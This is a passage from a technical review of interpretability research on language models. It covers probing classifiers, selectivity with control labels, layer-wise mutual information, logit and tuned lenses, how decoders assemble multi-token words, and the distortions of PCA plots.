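Each row of X is one training word's hidden state. The matching row of Y has a 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, I is the identity matrix, and λ (0.01 here) keeps the weights small. A second, nonlinear probe, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 64 hidden units, can find distinctions that a linear probe can't.

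A probe can label parts of speech with high accuracy even if the vector holds no information about grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb just by identifying the word. This shortcut works well because most words have one usual part of speech.

### Control labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe relies on memorizing each word's label. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might always be labeled a preposition. These control labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on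 the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It was barely more accurate on the real labels but much better at memorising the control labels. With 10 hidden units, the MLP's selectivity rose to 16.6 points, and its accuracy on the real labels was still 97.2%.

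Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. These are the linear probe's results for ELMo's two layers and for an untrained network that received the same input vectors:

| Vectors | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes predict part of speech more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2, where they barely do better than on an untrained network, but their selectivity is clearly highest at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read at layer 1, and that the probe uses it there to predict part of speech.

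*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because control labels remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it has a single control label. The best solution to the control task is a lookup table, which makes it a poor match for a linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell sharply when the probes read a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. A rise in selectivity from one layer to the next may therefore mean only that the word itself has become harder to identify.

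### The layer hierarchy claimed for BERT

Around 2019, researchers settled on a tidy account of BERT, in which the lower layers express surface features, the middle layers syntax and the upper layers meaning. Much of the support came from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They trained a series of probes on the 24-layer BERT-large, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much the score rose with each addition. If Δ(l) is the gain from layer l, the expected layer for a task is:

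Σ l × Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l), summed over layers 1 to 24

Other probes read a weighted mixture of all the layers, and the weights gave an average layer for each property. Both measures put part of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

An expected layer is an average, so it may fall at a layer where the score doesn't rise. If the score rises by 6 points at layer 1, 2 points at layer 2 and 2 points at layer 12, the expected layer is 34/10 = 3.4. The formula also leaves out what the probe gets right at layer 0, which for part of speech was 89% of the labels. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Information about some semantic tasks was spread over nearly the whole network.

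Tenney and colleagues stressed that the order holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to organisation (the sports team) only after identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. They also found that part-of-speech accuracy changed across the layers differently for different word classes, so a statement like "part of speech peaks in the middle" averages over several patterns. Probes recognised nouns early and verbs later. Accuracy for closed word classes, such as pronouns, rose until about layer 6 and then levelled off, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in the upper layers.

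### Inflection and word identity in 25 models

Li and Subramani revisited the question with 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, and text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, their probes predicted inflection, such as plural or past tense, and the lexeme, which is the dictionary word that forms like "walk" and "walked" share.

For English inflection, the linear probes scored between 0.90 and 0.98 in every model at all reported depths. Accuracy changes little across layers partly because it is already 0.90 to 0.94 at layer 0, where the vector contains no context. The form of the word is enough to identify most inflections, as "-ed" is in "walked". The English labels also mix tense, number and degree of comparison, so a probe can get many of them right by telling nouns, verbs and adjectives apart. Comparatives and superlatives are harder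 to classify, but they make up only 1.3% of the words and hardly affect the average.

Li and Subramani report a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and conclude that models keep it in stable, linearly readable form. In English, though, selectivity starts lower, between 0.02 and 0.35 at layer 0, and then rises, almost entirely because accuracy on the control labels falls. In BERT-base, control accuracy drops from 0.59 at layer 0 to 0.34 at the last layer, while accuracy on real inflections goes from 0.93 to 0.95. The probe predicts inflection equally well even as the word itself becomes harder to identify, which is decent evidence that later layers represent inflection separately from the particular word.

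Lexeme accuracy behaves differently. These are linear-probe results for English at five relative depths:

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

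Li and Subramani describe a decline with depth that is steep and steady in the encoders but partly reverses in several decoders. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a similar curve in newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. When they used probes to identify the input token from its hidden state, accuracy started high, reached its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and then fell again near the end.

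In other languages, lexeme accuracy may start low. For Russian in Qwen2.5-7B, it is 0.32 at layer 0, 0.96 a quarter of the way through the layers, and 0.70 at the final layer. It probably starts low because the probes use only a word's last token, which gains information about the earlier tokens through attention. In a small model trained only on Russian, with a tokenizer built for Russian, accuracy starts at 0.90.

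The largest drop the paper describes is in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25, but its tables don't show that drop for either probe. The linear probe's score falls from at least 0.95 a quarter of the way through the layers to between 0.61 and 0.80 at the last layer. The MLP probe ends at 0.23 to 0.44, but it never scores above 0.81.

### Why is lexeme selectivity so low?

In English, the linear probes' selectivity for lexemes is mostly between 0.05 and 0.18 after layer 0, but Li and Subramani report it as close to zero and infer that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. A larger problem with this inference is that control labels are poorly suited to testing for lexemes. Each word form has a fixed control label and nearly always a fixed lexeme, so the probe can solve both tasks by identifying the form. Predicting the lexeme is easier only because several forms, like "walk"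 and "walked", share a lexeme.

If that is right, selectivity should depend on how many forms a lexeme has in the data. The table compares this ratio with the linear probe's selectivity halfway through Qwen2.5-7B:

| Language | Word forms | Lexemes | Forms per lexeme | Lexeme selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 11,237 | 11,184 | 1.00 | −0.001 |
| German | 31,890 | 24,140 | 1.32 | 0.104 |
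| English | 11,720 | 7,848 | 1.49 | 0.121 |
| French | 24,485 | 13,804 | 1.77 | 0.145 |
| Russian | 59,830 | 20,943 | 2.86 | 0.218 |
| Turkish | 11,680 | 3,776 | 3.09 | 0.003 |

Five of the six languages fall in the predicted order. The exception is Turkish, which also has by far the smallest dataset. In Chinese, nearly every lexeme has only one form, so the real and control tasks are almost identical and selectivity must be close to zero whatever the model represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as inconclusive, and for word identity it is inconclusive at best.

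Li and Subramani are cautious about comparing the two properties. English has eight inflection labels and thousands of lexemes, and rare words account for most of the errors. The difference in the number of labels could by itself make the lexeme curve fall while the inflection curve stays flat. For example, eight labels could be spaced 100 units apart along a line, and 800 labels one unit apart. If context shifts every vector by up to two units, a probe will still separate the eight labels perfectly but will confuse many of the 800.

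They also probed models saved during training. In OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, inflection accuracy was high from the earliest checkpoints, while lexeme accuracy tended to fall as training went on. The labels were the same at each checkpoint, so their number can't explain the fall.

### Steering that only the probe has judged

Li and Subramani also tested whether changing a word's hidden state could change its inflection. They averaged the hidden states for each inflection category, calculated a vector from the differences between the averages, and added it to the states of other words. To steer "jumped" towards "-ing", for example, they added a vector from the "-ed" average to the "-ing" average. In most models, this changed the predicted category 98% to 100% of the time at every layer.

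However, this prediction came from their linear probe, not the language model. Suppose past-tense states average (1, 0), "-ing" states average (−1, 0), and the probe classifies by the sign of the first number. If we add five times the difference, or (−10, 0), to a past-tense state, the probe will almost always classify it as an "-ing" form, even if the model makes no use of that number. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured the classifier's response and not the text a model would generate. The result therefore confirms that the categories lie in consistent directions, which the probes' accuracy had already suggested, but it doesn't show whether the model would treat "jumped" any differently.

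The abstract also links weaker steering to models whose effective dimension collapses in the middle layers. The one exception in the detailed results is DeBERTa-v3-large, where steering suddenly weakens about three quarters of the way through its layers, but that model has no such collapse.

### Where are ratings of meaning easiest to predict?

Tikhomirova and Wulff probed five encoders and five decoders, including BERT-large and Qwen3-32B, for 58 psycholinguistic features, such as how often people use a word, how pleasant or concrete they find it, and how quickly they recognise it. Because the linear probes predicted numbers rather than labels, the researchers scored them by R², the share of a feature's variation that a probe predicts. R² is 1 when the predictions are perfect and negative when they are worse than always guessing the average.

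In the same models, the curves had sharper, later peaks when the word was presented alone. They were much flatter with the fixed question or the average over 50 sentences, and scores stayed at 80% to 90% of the best across large parts of the network. Adding context improved the median score by about 0.11. Much of the apparent concentration of these features in particular layers therefore came from testing words without context.

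A more stable result was that frequency and similar features tended to peak earlier than pleasantness, concreteness and social meaning. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared features by their centre of mass, an average depth weighted by how far each layer's score exceeds the worst layer's. With averaged contexts, the order of these centres correlated above 0.30 between every pair of models, reaching more than 0.70 within the encoders and within the decoders. This order resembles the old account of BERT, but it can rest on small differences in readability. For example, scores of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.81 at one third, two thirds and the full depth give a centre of 0.78, although the feature is almost equally readable at all three.

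To compute their selectivity, which also differs from Hewitt and Liang's, they shuffled the ratings among the words, retrained the probe and subtracted the new R² from the original. Each word has only one vector, so the test words are all new to the probe and it can't score well by memorising. The shuffled R² was always negative, from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting it raises the score, and raises it more for layers where the probe overfits noise more badly. A layer with an R² of 0.50 and a shuffled R² of −0.30 gets a selectivity of 0.80, while a layer with 0.55 and −0.10 gets 0.65.

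This affects one of their main findings, that the last layer is never the best by selectivity. In encoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 7% of cases by selectivity, but in 30% by plain R². In decoders the figure was below 1% by either measure, so the case against using late layers is much stronger for decoders. For whole texts, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) also reports that intermediate layers beat the last one in all the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models it covers. The best vectors often came from the second normalisation step of a layer about 60% of the way up the model.

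### What does a falling curve mean?

When a linear probe's accuracy falls, the information may be gone, or it may remain in a form the probe can't use. Suppose occurrences of "cell" in the prison sense lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those in the biological sense lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two senses, but the product of the coordinates is 1 for the prison sense and −1 for the biological sense.

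Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth. BERT-base supports this, since the MLP probe's lead over the linear probe on lexemes grows from 0.05 at layer 0 to 0.16 three quarters of the way up. In 13 of the 16 decoders in their English tables, however, the MLP does worse than the linear probe at the last layer. In GPT-2 Small, it scores 0.08 there, while the linear probe scores 0.53 from the same vectors. The MLP therefore missed information that was present, which shows that a probe's score is only a lower bound on what can be read from a layer. It may have done so because it had to distinguish thousands of lexemes using 64 hidden units.

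Rizwan and colleagues found that a linear probe's accuracy at identifying a token dips and then recovers across the layers. The token's own vector must have held the information all along, in a form the probe couldn't read as well during the dip. No other vector could have restored it, beyond what can be guessed from the preceding text, because a decoder's attention can't reach later tokens and the model computes the states of earlier tokens without seeing this one.

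A probe's accuracy also depends on the vectors it receives. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell idiomatic sentences, such as those containing "bite the bullet", from conventional ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose to 0.975 in layers 12 to 16. In Gemma-3-1B, it was highest at layer 0, at 0.85, and fell almost to chance by the end. There were only 40 sentences, so 0.975 means 39 correct. The layer-0 score must come from the choice of words, because the vectors at that layer contain no context. At each layer, the probe received only 15 coordinates, chosen for their contribution to the largest variation. The distinction could therefore have moved into Gemma's other 1,137 coordinates when the probe's accuracy fell.

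Even the length of the hidden-state vectors can affect a probe's results. In ridge regression, doubling every hidden state has the same effect on the predictions as dividing the penalty λ by four. The same λ therefore constrains the probe less at layers with longer vectors, unless the researcher first brings all layers to a common scale.

Measurements based on nearest neighbours may differ from those based on probes. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) scores how far a string's nearest neighbours share its morphological family. In an ordinary model with 124 million parameters, the score dropped from 0.28 at the embedding to 0.16 after the first layer. Li and Subramani's probes read inflection from GPT-2 Small, a model of the same size, with accuracies of 0.94 at layer 0 and 0.95 a quarter of the way up. Both results can hold because a probe needs only a few useful directions.

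A flat accuracy curve can hide changes between layers, because gains for some words can cancel losses for others. De Vries and colleagues compared the part-of-speech predictions of 26 probes, one for each layer of their two models. For about 85% of the test words, all 26 probes were correct. On the rest, probes in the upper half of the layers confused verbs with determiners less often and nouns with adjectives more often. The hardest cases in English inflection, forms with more than one function, haven't been checked this way. Li and Subramani didn't examine them separately. Testing words like "put", which can be past or present, would show whether their flat curve for inflection reflects grammar worked out from context or just the spelling of the word.

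## What does a word's vector lose and gain on the way to the output?

A decoder that reads "cell" starts with a vector for that word and has to end with one that predicts the next word, "until". Across the layers, the vector therefore has to carry less information about the current word and more about the next one. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured this change layer by layer and compared models trained on three tasks. Work on large decoders supports much of their account, but it also suggests that most of the information the vector seems to lose remains in a less accessible form.

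### Measuring what a vector reveals

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a token is equally likely to be "cell" or "door". The uncertainty is 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the vector settles which word it is, the mutual information between word and vector is 1 bit. If the vector only shifts the odds to 75% against 25%, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.19 bits. In general:

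I(word; vector) = H(word) − H(word | vector)

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, with the sum taken over the possible words. The second term is the average entropy that remains once the vector is known.

The mutual information between a word and its hidden state is hard to calculate because practically no two hidden states are identical, so there are no repeats to count. Voita and colleagues instead collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted their vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between the word and the cluster number. If each cluster held only one word, the mutual information would equal the full entropy of the words, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 equally common ones.

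### One architecture, three training tasks

The models all had six layers, 512 dimensions and the same starting weights, and were trained on the same English sentences, taken from 5.8 million English–German pairs. One model learned to predict the next word. A second, trained like BERT, had to recover a random 15% of the words, most of which were replaced with a blank marker. The third, the encoder of a translation system, passed its vectors to a separate network that wrote the German. The patterns were the same with French, with smaller datasets and with other starting weights.

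The design isolates the effect of the task much better than a comparison of published models, which also differ in size, data and tokenizer. But the left-to-right model can attend only to earlier words, while the other two can attend to the whole sentence, so a contrast with the left-to-right model could come from either the task or this difference in attention.

In the left-to-right model, information about the current word fell from layer to layer. It fell much less sharply in the translation encoder, which makes sense because the German translation depends on the exact English words in the input. In the masked model, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

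They also measured how much information the vector held about the word each model had to predict. In the left-to-right and masked models, this information increased with depth, while information about the input word decreased. For the masked model, they took this second measurement only at positions where a random word had replaced the original. If "banana" had replaced "cell", the vector held less information about "banana" and more about "cell" in later layers.

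That detail matters for interpreting the recovery in the first test, where every input word was intact and so was also the correct answer. The top layers build up the word the model predicts for the position. When that word is the same as the input word, building it up looks like recovering the input.

No calculation can add information about its own input, so the vectors of one layer, which the model computes from those of the layer below, can't together gain information about the sentence. But a single token's vector can, because attention brings in information from other tokens. Some of those tokens attended to "cell" in lower layers, and their vectors may still contain information about it. A word like "prisoner" also makes "cell" easier to guess. A decoder has almost no way to recover information like this, because the earlier tokens' vectors never contained the current word.

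### Neighbours, change and influence

Voita and colleagues checked these results without clustering. They picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most common, took 1,000 occurrences of each, and found the vectors closest to each occurrence. To test word identity, they added 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar embeddings (for "is", these included "are", "was" and "were") and counted how many of the nearest vectors belonged to the same word. The curves closely resembled those for mutual information. This supports the earlier results, but both methods depend on distances between vectors, so a few large coordinates unrelated to the word could distort both in the same way.

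The same method can track sentence position and adjacent words. An occurrence's five nearest neighbours had similar positions in their sentences through more layers in the translation encoder than in the other two models. Across the layers of the left-to-right model, the previous word mattered less in determining which vectors were close, and the next word mattered more. In the masked model, adjacent words mattered most at layer 2.

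They also used supertags, detailed grammatical labels that describe what a word combines with to its left and right. The label for a transitive verb, for example, specifies a noun phrase on each side. The left-to-right model first gathered information about the left-hand part of the label, then lost it as it gained information about the right-hand part. So the trade-off between past and future applies to grammar as well as to particular words.

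Voita and colleagues ran two further tests using PWCCA, the weighted correlation score for comparing sets of vectors. In the first, they compared neighbouring layers for groups of more and less frequent words. In the second, they measured how much a word influences the rest of its sentence. They blocked attention to the word from the other tokens at one layer, then compared the other tokens' vectors with those from a normal run.

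| Training task | Change from layer to layer | Words that change most | Influence of rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | no steady trend | frequent ones, though the gap closes near the top | extreme at every layer |
| Masked | no steady trend | rare ones, when the model rebuilds identity | not the strongest in the lower layers |
| Translation | shrinks steadily with depth | frequent ones, at every layer | extreme at the first layer |

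The result for the masked model may help explain why, in Wang and Kuo's measurements of BERT, rarer words changed more unevenly across the layers. However, the comparison between frequency groups could make frequent words seem to change more even if each vector moved by the same amount, because PWCCA depends on how the vectors in a group differ from one another. In a group of thousands of different rare words, much of that difference is word identity, which tends to persist between layers. In a group of a few very common words, the difference is mainly contextual information, which every layer revises.

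Voita and colleagues suspected that the masked model relies less on rare words in its early layers because its training sometimes replaces words at random, so an odd word may be an error. They retrained the other two models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, and the extreme influence of rare words disappeared. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they changed only the training input. The influence scores are less exact. Attention weights must add up to one, so blocking a word also raises the weights of all the others, and the score includes the effect of that change. For example, if a token's attention weights on three words are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first word raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

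### The limits of the estimate

Sorting vectors into clusters discards information. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. Context sets the first to 10 or −10, and the word sets the second to 1 for "cell" or −1 for "door". Two clusters will divide the vectors by context, and each will contain both words in equal numbers. The estimated information about the word will be 0 bits, although the second coordinate identifies the word perfectly. A falling curve may therefore mean only that other sources of variation have grown larger.

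The limited number of occurrences causes an error in the other direction. There are 10 million possible combinations of a word and a cluster but only 5 million occurrences, so some words and clusters will appear related by chance. If all words and all clusters were equally common, clusters unrelated to the words would still appear to carry about 1.4 bits of information about them. This inflates the estimate most where clusters mix many words, which is where the real value is low. The error would therefore make a fall look smaller and couldn't have created one. Voita and colleagues warn that such estimates are difficult for vectors with many dimensions, which is why they used other methods for the rest of the paper.

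*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different hidden states in decoders under certain conditions, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all of them. If a word's last-layer vector identifies the entire text so far, it also identifies the word itself. The exact mutual information between the vector and the word is then as high at the last layer as at the embedding, so the decoder has lost no information about the word. However, a smaller share of the differences between vectors reflects the word, which makes the word harder for a given method to read. How easily the word can be read is still worth measuring, because later layers also have to read the vector with fairly simple operations.

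### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Mutual information gives the amount of information about the next word but not which word the model is heading towards. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, gives a direct view of that. It takes a hidden state from any layer and treats it as if it were the last one:

1. Apply the model's final normalisation to the hidden state.
2. Multiply the result by W, the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry.
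3. Turn the scores into probabilities with softmax.

LogitLens(h) = Norm(h) × W

In a simplified example without normalisation, W gives "until" the vector (1, 0) and "door" the vector (0, 1). A hidden state of (2, 1) at "cell" then gets scores of 2 and 1, which convert to probabilities of 73% for "until" and 27% for "door". Repeating this at every layer produces a series of predictions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes how these predictions typically start diffuse and become sharp by the final output.

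The logit lens relies on the fact that each layer only adds to the residual stream. It skips all the remaining layers, as if they would add nothing. This works reasonably well in GPT-2, where the predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) found that it often fails in other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, for example, the top guess in more than half of the layers was often the input word itself.

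They identified two causes. One is that the later layers may add roughly the same vector to every token. Skipping those layers then leaves out a constant that the final matrix relies on, so the lens favours some words whatever the input. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction at most layers differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits.

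The other cause is that layers can store the same information along different directions. If an earlier layer holds the example state rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1, 2), the logit lens gives "door" a probability of 95%. The rotated state still contains all the information about the prediction, but the lens decodes it using the final layer's coordinates, which are the wrong ones for this layer.

The tuned lens corrects both problems by giving each layer its own matrix A and vector b:

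TunedLens(h) = Norm(Ah + b) × W

A can undo a rotation, and b can supply the missing constant. Belrose and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The resulting predictions were much less biased, and their perplexity was lower in all the models they tested.

This training creates a new difficulty, because the lens can use any pattern that helps it predict the final output. At layer 0, the vector for "New" contains no context, but a tuned lens can learn that the model usually ends up predicting "York" after it, and so display "York" before the model has computed anything. Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this by finding the directions that the tuned lens relied on most and removing them from the model's hidden states. Those directions also tended to have an unusually large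 effect on the model's output.

Neither lens shows everything a vector contains. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the word that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked word. For instance, the prison sense of "cell" could affect a prediction twenty words later without ever raising the score of "prison" at the position of "cell".

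### How decoders put split words together

When the tokenizer splits a word, the vector at the last piece gains information about the whole word before it loses anything. For example, Llama 2 receives "Northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Of the four vectors, only the one at "astern" can draw on all the pieces, so the model has to assemble the word there.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this by splitting single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer of Llama2-7B, they checked whether the last piece's vector was closer to the whole word's embedding than to any other. The match rate was good from layer 8 onward, peaked above 80% at layer 15, and then declined, as expected if the upper layers shift to predicting the next word.

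Real multi-token words have no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the full word.

Removing the feed-forward outputs that pointed towards the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers for each word, cut retrieval from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. But this test is partly circular, because it removes the vectors that resemble the word's embedding and then checks whether the sum still resembles it. A second experiment is more convincing because it measures the model's answers. When asked for the capital of a country whose name had been split in two, the model was right 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to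 74% when randomly chosen feed-forward outputs were removed, and to 41% when the outputs that pointed to the country's name were removed.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the role of attention from that of the feed-forward part using pairs of words split into several tokens, where Llama2-7B assembled one word well and the other badly. They scored assembly by the cosine similarity, just before the final layer, between the vector at the word's last token and the vector of the same word as a single token. In the fifth of split words with the highest scores, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the fifth with the lowest scores.

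"Po-or" and "err-or" end in the same piece, so the last position can only get information about which word it belongs to through attention. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on both words and copied the second layer's attention output at that position from one run into the other. On average over 6,409 such pairs, this moved the second run 53% of the way toward representing the first run's word. For pairs like "fo-lder" and "fo-od", which share their first piece, copying the attention output moved it only 1% of the way, while copying the feed-forward output moved it 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last one.

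The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested, which came from eight families. It took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

The two groups disagree about what the feed-forward part does. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves stored words from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup, because the score rose smoothly as they scaled the second layer's feed-forward output from zero to its normal size. But a lookup could also produce a smooth rise, since adding half of a stored vector would move the sum partway toward it. Busigin and Pinter's evidence is also limited to words that are normally one token, because their method needs the intact word for comparison. It therefore excludes rare names and technical terms, where assembly matters most.

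In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours from one hidden state. At the last token of a multi-token word, or of a name like "Star Wars", accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues take this erasure as a sign that the model has replaced the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

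"Erasure" overstates the loss, though, because Kaplan and colleagues recovered the full spelling of most multi-token words from a single vector at layers 5 to 7 of the same Llama 2 model. The pieces must still be recoverable from that vector, in a form that the model can use but a linear probe trained on ordinary tokens can't decode.

Erasure is also an unreliable way to tell which words a model treats as units. Feucht and colleagues devised an erasure score and used it to search 500 Wikipedia articles. Multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the sequences found in Llama-2-7b, but only 5% in Llama-3-8b. In both models, the search missed nearly all the multi-token words in the articles.

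Hidden states for different token splits of the same text also converge in models that process program code. *TokDrift* (2025) made small changes to names and spacing that altered the tokens, and compared the hidden states at the last token of each affected sequence before and after the change. Their similarity started near 0 at the input and rose with depth.

### How much of the 2019 account holds in larger models?

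The finding that a word's vector gains information about the next word has held up best. The lenses show next-word predictions forming over the layers of many decoders, some with as many as 20 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) returned to mutual information, measuring it in an eight-layer decoder after a trained network had turned the hidden states into discrete codes. Among the states at earlier positions, those in the last layer carried the most information about the upcoming prediction. Some advantage for that layer is expected, because the study represents the prediction by a code for the last layer's own state.

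The loss of information about the current word is less steady in OPT-2.7b than in Voita and colleagues' small model. Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, trained a linear map to recover the input tokens from the hidden states. In OPT-2.7b, recovery improved from the bottom layer to the middle and then declined towards the output. The late decline agrees with Voita and colleagues' 2019 result. The embedding already identifies the token, so the early improvement must mean that the token became easier to recover with a linear map.

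They convert the proportion of tokens recovered, P, into a minimum for the mutual information:

I ≥ P × log(V − 1) − H(P)

V is the size of the vocabulary and H(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. With P = 0.8 and 50,000 tokens, the minimum is 11.8 bits. But the formula assumes all tokens are equally common. If one token made up 80% of a text, always guessing it would also give P = 0.8, and the result would be 11.8 bits even if the vectors contained no information about the token. The shape of the curve across layers is therefore more informative than any conversion into bits.

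Later results don't show the masked model's late recovery as clearly. Wang and colleagues found a gradual decline from the first layer to the last in RoBERTa-large, and the performance of the probes for dictionary words in BERT-base also declined steadily. Both models pass the last hidden state through one more small network before scoring the vocabulary, so part of the reconstruction may happen there. The 2019 curve may also depend on the model having only six layers.

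Voita and colleagues suggested that left-to-right models might be a poor source of general-purpose vectors, because their top layer has lost information about the current word and has no access to later words. Later results support the point about the top layer, but vectors from an earlier layer often work better. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored every layer of several models on 32 text tasks, such as classification and clustering. The best layer was often near the middle and beat the last one by an average of 2% to 16%, depending on the model. This was true of BERT as well as of decoders, so the last layer's weakness isn't limited to left-to-right models.

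Skean and colleagues also argue that left-to-right training makes a model compress its input in the middle layers. They used an entropy score that is low when a few directions dominate a text's vectors. In the middle layers, this score dropped sharply in Pythia, a left-to-right decoder, but stayed high in BERT. Among five image models, only the one trained to predict the next image patch showed the same drop.

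A single extreme token can produce such a dip, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed for Llama 3. Skean and colleagues themselves found that entropy fell only mildly in the outputs of attention and the feed-forward parts, but markedly once the model had added these to the residual stream. A very long vector that persists in the stream would have this effect. The dip is therefore weak evidence that ordinary words lose information in the middle layers.

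Jiang and colleagues measured where a model's main directions of variation turn most sharply, and they see the results as support for the 2019 account. On average, the sharpest turn came 56% of the way up in encoders, 78% in base decoders and 89% in decoders trained for search. This order would be expected if encoders do most of their context encoding halfway up. But the measurements use one vector per text, and we can't tell from a sharp turn whether the vectors were losing information about the current word, forming a prediction of the next one or doing something else.

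## What do PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve, and what do they distort?

Many claims about layers rest on two-dimensional plots, in which each dot represents a hidden state of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers usually make these plots with principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE or UMAP. PCA drops most of the directions in which the points vary and shows the remaining ones without distortion. t-SNE and UMAP rearrange the points so that close neighbours stay close, which makes groups easy to see but the distances between them unreliable.

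### How PCA places points

PCA subtracts the average vector and finds the direction along which the points vary most, which is the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A PCA plot shows each point's coordinates on the first two components, so each axis corresponds to a specific direction in the original space.

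PCA only drops coordinates, so two points are never further apart in the plot than in the full space. A visible gap is therefore real, but points that overlap in the plot may be far apart along the third or a later component.

The share of variance that the two components explain is also the share of the average squared distance that the plot preserves. For example, in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two components explained 6.6% of the variance, so distances in the plot were typically about a quarter of their true length. The plot showed little useful structure, even though the paragraphs did form groups by topic.

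Distinct groups can overlap in a PCA plot. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, generated ten well-separated clusters in ten dimensions, all equally far from one another, and many of them overlapped in the PCA plot. The centres of ten equidistant clusters spread evenly over nine dimensions, so any two components capture only two ninths of the variance between the centres.

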